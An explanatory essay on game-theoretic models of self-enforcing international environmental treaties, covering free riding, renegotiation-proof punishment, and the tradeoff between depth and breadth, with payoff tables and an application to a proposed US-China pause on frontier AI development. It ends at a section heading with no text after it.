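# What models of self-enforcing environmental treaties imply for limits on AI

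## What makes a treaty self-enforcing, and what depth and breadth mean

In international environmental agreements, states limit an activity that harms other states as well as themselves, such as burning fossil fuels or making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nobody has the authority to make a state join, stay in, or keep its promises. Economists who study these treaties therefore ask whether a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond. Much of the theory comes from the economist Scott Barrett, who concluded in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) that full cooperation among a great many countries holds only when they have little to gain from it.

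Some proposals call for rival powers to agree to slow or pause the development of more capable AI systems. Such an agreement would also have no outside enforcer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes Barrett's idea that a treaty's own terms must make joining and complying worthwhile, and applies it to a pause between two AI powers.

### Why countries free ride

Suppose two countries share a problem, and each can either restrain itself or carry on as before. A country gives up 4 by restraining itself, and its restraint brings each of the two countries a benefit of 3. If only one country restrains itself, it ends up 1 worse off and the other ends up 3 better off. The table lists the payoffs, with country A's first.

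| | B restrains | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A carries on** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses these payoffs, and one of Barrett's numerical cases produces them too. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it carries on. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B restrains itself, and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both carry on and get 0, although each would get 2 if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

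Gan describes much the same problem in AI. A country that pauses alone is exposed to its rival's progress. Under the payoffs Gan assumes, a joint pause benefits both countries because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without either country falling behind the other. But each still has an incentive to advance in secret.

Barrett's model extends the story to any number of countries. Each country that restrains itself loses 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country in the world, including itself and those that don't restrain themselves. A benefit that nobody can withhold from anybody is a public good. Barrett's examples are the ozone layer and a stable climate, and he notes that trade agreements do not fit the model. If ten countries all restrain themselves, each gets 10 × 3 − 4 = 26. If one of them stops, it gets 9 × 3 = 27, a gain of 1, while the other nine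 lose 3 each.

That is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. The free rider in this example does 27 units of damage to others to gain 1 unit for itself, and all ten countries face the same temptation. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a paper in this tradition, still cites free riding as the reason such models tend to produce gloomy results.

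### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

Countries deal with each other year after year, though, and a country that violates a treaty this year may be worse off later as a result. How much that later loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a country gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today. A period is the time the other countries need to notice a violation and respond. If a violation can stay hidden for a long time, periods are long and δ is low, even for a government that cares a good deal about the future.

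The simplest threat is the grim trigger. Every country restrains itself until one fails to, and after that no country restrains itself again. In the two-country table, a country that keeps to the agreement gets 2 in every period, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). A country that breaks it gets 3 once and 0 from then on. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ must be at least 1/3.

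In the same calculation for ten countries, compliance is worth 26/(1 − δ) and violation is worth 27, so δ need only reach 1/27. Oddly, cooperation under the grim trigger is therefore easier to sustain in a larger group, because a violator loses the restraint of nine other countries instead of one.

Folk theorems generalise the point. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the table the floor is 0, because a country can always carry on. An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. A folk theorem states that any feasible set of average payoffs that leaves every player above its floor can arise in equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a demanding version,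 in which players discount the future and carrying out each threat must be in every punisher's own interest, given what the others are doing. Their theorem covers all two-player games. For larger games it needs a technical condition, which they explain lets the players reward those who carried out a punishment.

A very wide range of arrangements passes this test. For example, a treaty could require A to restrain itself every year and B only every other year. A's payoff would average 0.5 and B's 2.5, both above the floor, so sufficiently patient countries could sustain it. The same countries could also sustain a pattern in which neither ever restrains itself. Barrett objects that a theory this permissive predicts nothing. The repeated game can explain why countries cooperate, which the one-shot game cannot, but it cannot explain why they sometimes fail to.

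### Why nobody believes the grim threat

If A does break the agreement, both countries get 0 forever under the grim trigger. Neither wants to abandon the punishment on its own, because a country that restrained itself while the other did not would get −1. Game theorists call this threat "subgame-perfect", which means that the countries' plans remain an equilibrium after any history of play, including violations.

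But A and B can talk to each other. Either can propose that they overlook the violation and start again, which would give each of them 2 per period instead of 0. Both would accept, because joint restraint is still worth having after the violation if it was worth having before. A can foresee this and expects to take its 3 and be back at 2 soon afterwards, so the threat does not deter it, and cooperation that depends on the threat cannot last. Barrett adds that the standard theory arbitrarily lets countries start a period of cooperation only once, at the very beginning. The diplomats who negotiated a treaty could meet again to change it.

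Farrell and Maskin turned this objection into a requirement. A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the players who must agree to cancel it would not all prefer to do so when the time comes. Their basic formal version, "weak" renegotiation-proofness, compares the futures that one agreement prescribes after different histories. The agreement fails if one of these futures is worse for every player than another, because the players would jointly switch to the better one. The grim trigger fails because it gives each player 0 after a violation and 2 otherwise. Farrell had proposed the idea in a 1983 manuscript, and Farrell and Maskin credit Bernheim and Ray with reaching the same condition independently.

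Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that two patient players can sustain cooperation under this requirement, contrary to what Farrell had at first conjectured. The proof uses punishments that benefit the punisher. With the payoffs in the table above, A could do penance for a violation by restraining itself for one period while B does not, after which both return to restraint. B gets 3 during the penance, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving A, so it has no reason to forgive.

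The penance also deters violations. A violation followed by penance gives A 3 and then −1, where compliance would have given it 2 and then 2. A gains nothing by violating if 3 − δ ≤ 2 + 2δ, which again means a discount factor of at least 1/3. Above that value, A also prefers serving its penance to postponing it. So with two countries, the agreement survives the new requirement at exactly the discount factors at which the grim trigger would have worked. Farrell and Maskin point out that this is unusual and depends on a special feature of the prisoners' dilemma, in which one player can push the other down to its floor while doing very well itself.

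With more countries, the punishers also hurt one another when they stop restraining themselves, which is the starting point for Barrett's pessimism. It also becomes less clear who must agree to drop a punishment. Farrell and Maskin thought their results would carry over formally to larger groups, but doubted their definition was the right one there, because a few of the players might strike a bargain without the rest. Later models of treaties differ on whose agreement is needed.

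### Joining and complying

So far, "breaking an agreement" has meant either failing to join it (a failure of participation) or failing to do what it requires after joining (a failure of compliance). Barrett observes that the theory of repeated games treats both as the same move, "defect", while international law distinguishes them. Customary law has a norm that states keep the treaties they have signed, but no norm that they sign treaties in the first place. Models of participation therefore use a separate test, under which a treaty's membership is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

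Canada's record under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how a compliance problem can become a participation problem. Harstad (2024) recounts in *On International Cooperation* that Canada joined, found it costly to comply during the first commitment period, and withdrew in 2011.

Participation in an AI treaty is hardest to secure from whichever country is ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats joining a treaty and defecting from it later as separate decisions. A country will stay out if it is likely to win the race, values winning highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. But the paper estimates that even a country with an 80 percent chance of winning might do better by joining, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of disaster, and the country behind could offer concessions to bring it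 in. Compliance becomes an issue once countries have joined, and in Gan's model it fails through a breakout, in which one country secretly advances while the other keeps to the pause.

Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether participation or compliance is harder to secure. Barrett holds that participation is harder. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so threats strong enough to stop members from leaving are also strong enough to stop them from cheating. Harstad argues that compliance can be harder, because countries adjust at once when another stays out but keep their promises until they discover that a member is cheating. Barrett's argument works if countries can see what the others do. That is roughly true of membership but much less true of a secret training run, so Harstad's worry looks more pressing for AI.

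### Depth and breadth

In the table a country can only restrain itself or carry on. Many models of emissions let it choose how much to emit, which makes it possible to measure an agreement's depth, meaning how far the agreement makes its members depart from what each would do without it. In Harstad's simplest example, every unit of emissions does damage *c* to each country, and the cost of an extra cut rises at a rate *b* as the cuts get larger. A country on its own cuts until the next unit costs it *c*. A group of *m* countries that takes account of the harm to all its members cuts until the next unit costs *mc*. The depth of the agreement is therefore (*m* − 1)*c*/*b* for each member. If *c*/*b* is 1, ten countries acting together would each cut nine units more than they would have cut on their own.

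Depth is measured against what countries would have done without the treaty, so a treaty can demand drastic action and still be shallow. Barrett argues that a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. If he is right, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out these chemicals, was much shallower for those countries than it looks.

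Breadth is how many of the countries that matter to the problem are members. Harstad contrasts the two main climate treaties. Kyoto placed substantial, legally binding cuts on only 37 countries, so it was deep and narrow. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each chooses its own pledge, which is not legally binding, so the agreement is broad and, by comparison, shallow.

The clearest example of depth in AI is a proposal called Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project and summarised by Gan. Under it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when systems reach the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs could take place only in audited clusters. This would be a very large departure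 from what the two countries would otherwise do, which is race. A broad and shallow arrangement would look more like a declaration in which nearly every government committed to publishing whatever safety policy it already had.

Whether Plan A is narrow is harder to say, since breadth counts only the countries whose participation matters. A treaty between the United States and China is broad enough only if no other country can build such systems or could become able to during a five-year pause.

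Under these definitions, a treaty can be both deep and broad. Harstad points out that a larger membership can even support deeper cuts, because a violator then has more cooperation to lose, much as in the ten-country sum above. Some models predict a tradeoff between depth and breadth, but only under particular assumptions about who punishes whom and whether anyone believes the threat. If the tradeoff also applies to AI, a restraint deep enough to reduce the danger may not hold among all the countries able to undo it.

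## The case that deep cooperation holds only among a few countries

With two countries, penance deters violations, and the injured country doesn't want to cancel it because it does better during the penance than it would by forgiving. Barrett is pessimistic about large treaties because he doubts that many injured countries would also prefer penance to forgiveness.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied a membership game, in which countries decide whether to join a treaty, and a repeated game whose players can renegotiate. He concluded from both that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one.

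The repeated game is easiest to follow in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, which Barrett revised in 1998 and published in 1999 as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*. Scholars of international relations believed both that countries can sustain cooperation through reciprocity and that only small groups can do it. Barrett wanted to reconcile these ideas. The economist Mancur Olson had put forward the second in 1965, with an intuitive argument but no proof. The folk theorems support reciprocity but conflict with the second idea, because they allow sufficiently patient players to cooperate in a group of any size. Barrett claims that Olson's conjecture follows once countries can renegotiate.

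### The payoffs

Suppose there are *N* identical countries, and *z* of them restrain themselves. Each country then gets one of two payoffs:

- a country that carries on gets *bz*
- a country that restrains itself gets −*c* + *dz*

Here *c* is the cost of restraint. Each additional country's restraint is worth *b* to a country that does not restrain itself and *d* to one that does. These letters are Barrett's, and *b* and *c* have different meanings in Harstad's emissions example. Setting *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4 gives the payoffs in the earlier ten-country example.

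Barrett restricts these numbers so that the game is a prisoners' dilemma, which means a country must do better by carrying on, whatever the others do. If *z* other countries restrain themselves, this requires *bz* > −*c* + *d*(*z* + 1). When no others do, the inequality becomes *c* > *d*, so no country would restrain itself alone. He also assumes that *d* is at least as large as *b*. If *d* is larger, restraint has increasing returns, since a country gains more from others' restraint when it restrains itself too. Each additional country that restrains itself must also raise the total payoff of all countries, so the best outcome for the world is for all *N* to restrain themselves, which Barrett calls full cooperation.

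### How Getting-Even works

The countries need a punishment for violations. Barrett considers tit-for-tat, in which a country copies what the other did last time, and rejects it because a single violation sets off an endless series of alternating violations. Either country could do better by breaking the pattern, so the strategy fails even the ordinary test of subgame perfection.

He uses a related strategy, Getting-Even, which van Damme had worked out for two players. Under it, a country restrains itself unless some other country has carried on more often than it has. Suppose country A violates the treaty in period 1. In period 2 the others carry on, because A has carried on more often than they have, and A does penance by restraining itself alone. By period 3 every country has carried on exactly once, so they all return to restraint.

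For this to work, A must not gain by violating. Barrett assumes discount rates are close to zero, so payoffs in neighbouring periods can be added together. A gets *b*(*N* − 1) from its violation and −*c* + *d* from its penance. If it had complied, it would have got −*c* + *dN* in each of the two periods. In the ten-country example, violation and penance bring A 27 − 1 = 26, against 52 for complying. Barrett shows that under his assumptions no country gains by violating, however many countries there are. Refusing to do penance doesn't help A either, because it gets 0 in the meantime and still has to do the penance afterwards.

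Each punisher must also be willing to punish when the others do. If one of the nine punishers restrained itself during A's penance, it would get 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 in that period. It would then have the best record, so in the next period it could carry on while everyone else restrained themselves, and get 27, for a total of 29. If it had joined in the punishment, it would have got 3 and then 26, which is also 29. So it gains nothing by refusing to punish, and Barrett shows that this holds in general as long as *d* is at least *b*.

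So far, the number of countries has made no difference.

### Why a large group would rather forgive

The trouble starts when the punishers consider forgiving A together. During the penance only A restrains itself, so each punisher gets *b*. If they all overlook the violation and return to restraint at once, each gets −*c* + *dN*. They prefer to go through with the punishment only if

*b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*, which is the same as *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

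Barrett extends Farrell and Maskin's requirement from two players to any number. A, the country being punished, always prefers being forgiven to doing penance, so if the punishers also want to forgive, nobody objects.

The table shows what happens as the group grows, with *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4.

| Countries in the treaty | Each punisher's payoff during the penance | Each punisher's payoff if they forgive |
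|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 26 |
| 200 | 3 | 596 |

Each punisher's payoff during the penance stays at 3 however many punishers there are, because only one country is restraining itself. The payoff from forgiving grows with the number of countries in the treaty. In a two-country treaty, the punisher gives up a joint arrangement worth 2 and gets a free ride worth 3. In a treaty of 200 countries, each of the 199 punishers gives up the restraint of 198 other countries that complied in order to punish the violator. A longer penance would not make punishing more attractive, since the punishers would face the same comparison in every period.

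Barrett's condition also covers a violator that refuses to do penance. If the condition holds, the other *N* − 1 countries gain nothing by restraining themselves without the violator, so they have no reason to let it free ride. The ten-country treaty fails the condition. The nine remaining countries would each get 9 × 3 − 4 = 23 if they all kept restraining themselves without A, and 0 if none of them did. A could therefore break the treaty, refuse to do penance and expect the others to keep restraining themselves.

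More patience would not allow more countries to sustain the treaty. The countries in Barrett's model already care about the future almost as much as the present, and the limit on their number still applies.

### Two countries, four countries and 150

Two countries always meet this condition. In a prisoners' dilemma, if one country restrains itself, the other does better by not joining it, so *b* > −*c* + 2*d*, and therefore (*b* + *c*)/*d* is greater than 2. (The 1998 working paper prints the last inequality the wrong way round.) Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes a "huge qualitative difference" between games with two players and games with three. The argument that two AI powers could keep a deep agreement relies on the same difference.

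For larger groups, everything depends on the payoffs, and Barrett gives three numerical cases.

With *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, the limit is 7/3, so two countries can sustain full cooperation and three cannot.

With *b* = 2, *d* = 3 and *c* = 10, the limit is 12/3 = 4 countries. These payoffs satisfy all of Barrett's assumptions only when there are six or seven countries, so every group the game describes exceeds this limit. With six countries, each would gain 8 from full cooperation, but a punisher would get only 2 during a penance.

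With *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, the limit is 150. Barrett connects this number to the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued in 1984, when there were about 150 countries, that world politics has a small number of players even in global negotiations. In Barrett's model, cooperation can hold among 150 countries on some problems but fails with as few as three on others.

But the 150 countries gain very little from their treaty. Each bears a cost of 149 and receives benefits of 150, so it ends up 1 better off. Together they bear costs of 22,350 for a net gain of 150. A punisher also gets 1 during a penance, the same as under full cooperation, so it is just willing to punish. If 200 countries faced the same payoffs, full cooperation would leave each of them 51 better off, but the treaty could not last, because no punisher would give up 51 to receive 1.

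### Why the gains shrink as the numbers grow

The total gain from full cooperation, *N*(−*c* + *dN*), falls as *c* rises and grows as *d* rises. But the limit on the number of cooperating countries, (*b* + *c*)/*d*, grows as *c* rises and falls as *d* rises. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to sustain a treaty when they need one most. All the world's countries can cooperate fully only when doing so gains them little.

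In the condition *b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*, the right-hand side is each country's gain from the treaty, and the left-hand side is what one country's restraint is worth to a country that does not restrain itself. So a treaty can last only if each member gains no more from it than from free riding on one other country. Each member's benefit before costs is *dN*, and *b* is no larger than *d*, so members can keep at most a fraction 1/*N* of that benefit after costs. This limit is half for two countries and half of one percent for 200.

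"Small" means small relative to the costs and benefits of restraint. Making *b*, *c* and *d* all a thousand times larger would multiply the gain by a thousand and leave the limit unchanged. A treaty among 150 countries could therefore be worth a great deal of money, as long as its costs used up nearly all of its benefits.

The model implies that more countries can sustain restraint when it becomes more expensive, which is hard to believe. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi, 2004) applies this result to tradable emission quotas, which economists recommend because they make emission cuts cheaper. In the model, these quotas would reduce the number of countries willing to cut emissions.

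When the gains from cooperation are large in this game, the punishers become unwilling to interrupt a treaty that is doing them so much good. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains the result differently, arguing that large gains call for stiff penalties to deter free riding and that countries often can't credibly threaten such penalties. That explanation doesn't fit this game very well, because the temptation to violate is small when the gains are large. In the ten-country example, the treaty is worth 26 to each member and a violator gains only 1 in the period of its violation, compared with 1 and 148 in the 150-country example.

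Barrett's real-world example of small gains, the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, is also an awkward fit. If every industrial country would have wanted the ban on its own, as he argues, then *d* was larger than *c* for those countries, and they were not in a prisoners' dilemma.

### Whether other payoffs give the same result

Each country in this game either restrains itself or doesn't, and its payoff rises in a straight line with the number of countries that do. Other versions of the model drop these simplifications. One is in Barrett's (1995) report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*. It lets countries choose how much pollution to cut, with each further cut bringing less benefit than the last. In one of its examples, at most 67 countries can sustain full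 cooperation when a unit of cuts costs 0.99, 88 when it costs 0.75, and 102 when it costs 0.65. As the cost falls from 0.99 to 0.65, the gain that a given number of countries could make by cooperating falls by more than half.

More expensive cuts now mean fewer countries, the opposite of the effect in the simpler game. That removes the simpler game's strangest prediction, though larger gains still go with fewer countries. But 67 countries is more than a few. By the formulas in the FAO report, full cooperation among those 67 would raise their total cuts from about 34 units to 99, so this treaty would be both deep and fairly broad.

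Another example in the report is much less encouraging. Twenty rich countries can pay poorer countries to conserve biological diversity, but each donor would like the others to pay. Barrett used simulations to find how many donors could sustain full cooperation. The table shows how this number depends on how fast the cost of conservation rises, all else being equal.

| How steeply conservation costs rise | Gain from full cooperation among 20 donors | Most donors that can sustain it |
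|---|---|---|
| 10 | 204.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 182.3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 12.4 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 23 |

All twenty donors can cooperate fully only in the last case, where it gains them almost nothing.

Barrett warns in the same report that his conclusions come from rather special models and may not hold if those models are changed further. These examples partly support his warning. The maximum number of countries can be anything from none to over a hundred, although in every example gains and numbers move in opposite directions as the cost changes. Without an estimate of the payoffs, no one can use the theory to work out how many members are too many for a particular treaty.

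### What the limit depends on

Helland and Hovi list several of Barrett's assumptions that make cooperation easier than it would be in practice. In his model, countries see at no cost and without error what every other country did in the last period, and they can punish a violation immediately and with full force. Near-zero discount rates also help. If violations were hard to detect or governments were impatient, a treaty could fail even with few enough members to pass Barrett's test.

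Other assumptions make cooperation harder. The model treats countries as identical, so a violator is always a small part of a large group. If one member caused most of the harm, its penance would be worth much more to the others, and they would be less tempted to forgive it. The model also assumes that members can punish a violator only by ending their own restraint, which hurts every other member. Barrett acknowledges that a threat to restrict trade may sustain cooperation where the threat to end restraint cannot. In an appendix, he rules out letting only some of the members punish, but later models differ from his on this point.

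The case also depends heavily on the assumption that countries will drop a punishment whenever all the punishers would be better off without it. Barrett defends this assumption by pointing out that governments do renegotiate treaties, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did several times in ten years. This is good evidence that treaties remain open to change, but it doesn't show that governments reopen them to spare a violator punishment. A government that expects more violations might punish the first one to protect its reputation, even if the punishment also hurts the government itself. The punishers in Barrett's model have no such motive, because they expect a forgiven country to comply from then on.

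His result also covers only full cooperation. If a group is larger than the limit, the repeated game does not predict whether its members will cooperate a little or not at all. Helland and Hovi fill this gap by supposing that some countries sign a treaty and the rest stay out. The same calculation then applies to the signatories alone, so their number is still limited to (*b* + *c*)/*d*, no matter how many countries stay out. This gives two testable predictions. More players should cooperate when cooperation costs more, and the number who cooperate should not depend on the size of the group.

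Helland and Hovi tested both on students at the University of Oslo, who played for real money in groups of five or ten. In each round a student could keep a sum of money or give it up, and giving it up brought every member of the group 3 units. After each round there was a 90 percent chance of another. The table compares the share of students the theory predicted would contribute with the share who did.

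| | Contributing costs 6 | Contributing costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 5, predicted** | 60% | 100% |
| **Groups of 5, observed** | 42.7% | 17.1% |
| **Groups of 10, predicted** | 30% | 50% |
| **Groups of 10, observed** | 49.5% | 33.0% |

Contributions fell as the cost rose, although the theory predicted they would increase. In groups of ten, they fell further, to 22.7 percent, when the cost was 21. The number of contributors also depended on group size. At the lowest cost, about two students in a group of five contributed, compared with five in a group of ten.

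Helland and Hovi explained Getting-Even to the students and drew lots to choose the signatories, in case the students couldn't work out who was supposed to contribute. Contributions still fell as the cost rose, from 54.1 to 16.4 percent in the small groups and from 52.4 to 29.0 percent in the large ones.

These results are a good reason not to use the simple game to predict how cost affects cooperation, and Barrett's own model with variable cuts already implied the opposite of that game's prediction. They are weaker evidence on whether governments would forgive a violator. A contribution cost a student less than a dollar, and the students could not talk to each other, so nobody could propose overlooking a violation. Van Damme, whom Helland and Hovi quote on this point, thinks talking is irrelevant because the players can see for themselves that a punishment would hurt them all. If he is right,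 the students had everything they needed to behave as Barrett predicted, and the experiment also counts against Barrett's central mechanism.

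## Why treaties turn out narrow and deep or broad and shallow

In Barrett's repeated game, only a limited number of countries can all cooperate fully, but the game doesn't predict what a larger group will do. In Barrett's membership game, some countries can sign a treaty while the rest stay out. This often results in a treaty with few members, all of which restrain themselves completely. In later models, more countries join because the treaty requires less of each.

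### The membership game

The game has three stages. First, each country decides whether to join the treaty. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, choosing whichever option gives them the higher combined payoff. Finally, each non-member makes the same decision on its own. Barrett assumes that members never cheat on the agreement.

Outsiders carry on, as in any prisoners' dilemma. If the treaty has *k* members, each gets −*c* + *dk* when they all restrain themselves and 0 when they all carry on, so they restrain themselves only if *k* is greater than *c*/*d*.

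Barrett's example has five countries, with *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4. Because *c*/*d* is 4/3, a treaty's members will do nothing unless there are at least two of them.

| Members | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | – |

A treaty with two members is stable. If one of them leaves, the other won't restrain itself alone, and everyone gets 0. No outsider wants to join, because it would get 5 as the third member but gets 6 by staying out. In every larger treaty, a member gains 1 by leaving, because enough members remain for the treaty to continue.

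Two countries therefore join and get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. The total is 22, compared with 55 if all five restrained themselves.

The same reasoning works for any payoffs that meet Barrett's assumptions. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, provided there are that many countries. At that size the treaty would collapse if any member left, which is the only reason each member stays.

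Every country would rather stay out of a treaty, provided enough others join. Barrett notes that if countries decide one after another, the first to choose stay out and the last ones join. With five countries, the first three would refuse and the last two would sign. A government would therefore gain by committing early to staying out, if others believed the commitment.

Members also gain very little. A stable treaty has at most *c*/*d* + 1 members, so each member gains at most *d*, the benefit it gets from one other country's restraint.

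The world may do much better than the treaty's members. Suppose there are 200 countries, with *b* = *d* = 1. If restraint costs 149, 150 countries join and gain 1 each, while the 50 outsiders gain 150 each. The total gain is 7,650 of a possible 10,200, or three quarters. If restraint costs only 1.5, two countries join, and the total gain is 397 of a possible 39,700, or one percent. As in the repeated game, treaties achieve less when the possible gain is larger.

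### Why the members go ahead without the others

The five countries could try signing a treaty under which each restrains itself only if all the others do. If one stayed out, the other four wouldn't restrain themselves either, and the outsider would get 0 instead of 11. Barrett points out that full cooperation would always be possible if countries could be relied on to carry out such a treaty.

But if country A does stay out, the other four get 8 each by going ahead without it and 0 by cancelling. They can meet and change the treaty, so they go ahead, and A gets 12.

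The assumption that members always make their best joint choice makes the treaty deep, because they never settle for partial restraint when full restraint would benefit them more. It also keeps the treaty small, because they never give up their own gains to punish an outsider.

### Consensus treaties

*Consensus Treaties* (Barrett 2002) relaxes the usual rationality requirement and assumes that countries look for the most valuable treaty that all of them will join. Barrett concludes that countries will often do better this way, and he uses the result to explain when a broad but shallow treaty is better than a narrow but deep one.

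His model is a repeated game with linear costs and benefits. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, a later article that builds on this work, says that in this model every country joins, but each cuts its pollution by less than would be best for the group. Countries that renegotiate after a violation consider only whether to return to the original arrangement, not whether to replace it with a deeper one, although all of them would gain from a deeper treaty if it could last.

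This example, which is not Barrett's, shows how depth falls as the number of countries grows. We still assume that *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, and that the countries are very patient, but a treaty can now require partial restraint. At a depth of 50 percent, a country bears half the cost of full restraint and provides half the benefit. A violator does penance by restraining itself fully for one period, while all the others suspend their restraint.

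Each punisher gets *d* during the penance. If the punishers forgive the violator instead, each gets the treaty's depth multiplied by (*dN* − *c*), so they are willing to punish only if the depth is no more than *d*/(*dN* − *c*). The table compares the deepest treaty that meets this condition with the narrow treaty from the membership game, in which two countries restrain themselves fully.

| Countries | Deepest treaty all can hold | Each country gets | Total | Total under the narrow treaty |
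|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 27% | 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 10 | 12% | 3 | 30 | 52 |

With three or more countries, each gets a payoff of exactly 3, no matter how many there are. If the treaty gave them more, they would rather forgive a violator than punish it.

When all five countries join the broad treaty, each gets more than the 2 that a member of the narrow treaty gets, but less than the 6 that an outsider gets. Gains are equal under the broad treaty, but their total is lower, so in this example the world does better when two countries restrain themselves fully and three do nothing.

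Other payoffs reverse this. With three countries, *b* = *d* = 10 and *c* = 19, the narrow treaty gives its two members 1 each and the outsider 20, for a total of 22. A consensus treaty could reach 91 percent of full restraint and give all three countries 10 each, for a total of 30. Whether breadth is worth the loss of depth therefore depends on the payoffs and the number of countries.

Making the treaty shallower helps only because the penance is heavier than the treaty's normal requirement. Suppose a violator in the five-country treaty owed only the usual 27 percent. A punisher would get 27 percent of 3 during the penance and 27 percent of 11 by forgiving, so it would want to forgive at any depth.

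The illustration also assumes that the violator eventually does its penance. If it refused, the other four could get about 2.2 each by continuing their shallow treaty without it, compared with 0 if they suspended their restraint. The violator might count on them to continue, a risk that Barrett's original limit rules out.

A broad AI treaty at 27 percent of full restraint would be worth having only if partial restraint reduced the danger. By assumption, the danger in this game falls in exact proportion to restraint. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, argue that sufficiently patient countries don't have to give up depth to get breadth.

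### Modest targets in the membership game

Modest targets can also attract members without any penance. In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) studied a membership game in which countries choose how much to emit. In his examples, if members set the target that is best for them jointly, a stable treaty has two or three members, depending on how the benefits of emitting change as emissions rise.

The emissions example Harstad uses illustrates the limit of three. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country, and the cost of an extra unit rises by 1 with each unit cut. In a treaty with three members, each cuts two units more than it would alone. Each member gains 4 from the others' extra cuts and loses 2 on its own extra cuts, for a net gain of 2. If one member left, the other two would each still cut one unit more than they would alone, so the country that left would also gain 2. It therefore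 has no reason to leave.

In a treaty with four members, each makes three extra units of cuts and gains 4.5. A member that left would gain 6 from the extra cuts of the remaining three, so the treaty falls apart.

Finus then supposes that members cut emissions by less than would be best for them jointly. At the joint best, the last bit of cutting costs members about as much as it gains them, so they lose almost nothing by skipping it. A free rider loses the benefit of those cuts and saves no costs of its own. This makes staying out less attractive relative to joining, so a larger treaty can be stable.

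Harstad measures members' ambition by *w*, the weight each member gives to the other members' payoffs when it sets its own cut. Members with a weight of 1 maximise their joint payoff, while those with a weight near 0 do little more than they would have done alone. A treaty with *m* members is stable against departures if *m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*. The table applies this condition to a world of 21 countries, using the same payoffs as before.

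| Weight on other members | Most members | Extra cuts by each member | Total extra cuts | Each member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |

Each member makes two extra units of cuts in every row, so the broadest treaty is as deep as the narrowest. Members of a broader treaty care less about one another, but each has more fellow members to care about, and the two effects cancel out. The treaty of 21 is shallow only compared with full cooperation, under which each country would make 20 extra units of cuts and gain 200.

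The treaty of 21 is broader than the three-member treaty and no shallower, whereas in the consensus illustration depth fell from 100 percent to 12 percent. The two models differ on how much a broad treaty can achieve, but in both it falls short of full cooperation. *Modesty may pay!*, by Finus and Maus, also finds that modest targets can make treaties more successful without reaching the best possible outcome.

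The modest treaty works only if its targets stay modest. Once all 21 countries had joined, they would prefer to raise their cuts to 20. If they could do so freely, a country deciding whether to join would expect the increase and stay out.

Finus thinks the assumption is realistic, because governments do not act as if maximising their joint payoff. Several treaties on air pollution set the same percentage cut for every country, even though cuts cost some countries far more than others. The Helsinki Protocol, for example, called for a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels by 1993.

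Harstad suggests that the choice of bargaining procedure can keep targets low. He argues that countries give less weight to one another's interests when they choose their own pledges, as they do under the Paris Agreement, and that this helps explain why so many more countries made commitments under Paris than under Kyoto. This is plausible, but the Paris pledges are not legally binding, which would make the agreement easy to join under any procedure.

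Differences between countries can also favor a broad, shallow treaty. In another of Harstad's examples, some countries are willing to make large cuts and others only small ones. With the payoffs above, suppose ten eager countries could each cut five extra units without the reluctant ones, for a gain of 32.5 each. They would do better by settling for three units each, as long as this brought in at least four reluctant countries. Harstad adds that it might be better still to let the eager countries cut more than the reluctant ones.

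### Whether compliance is the real problem

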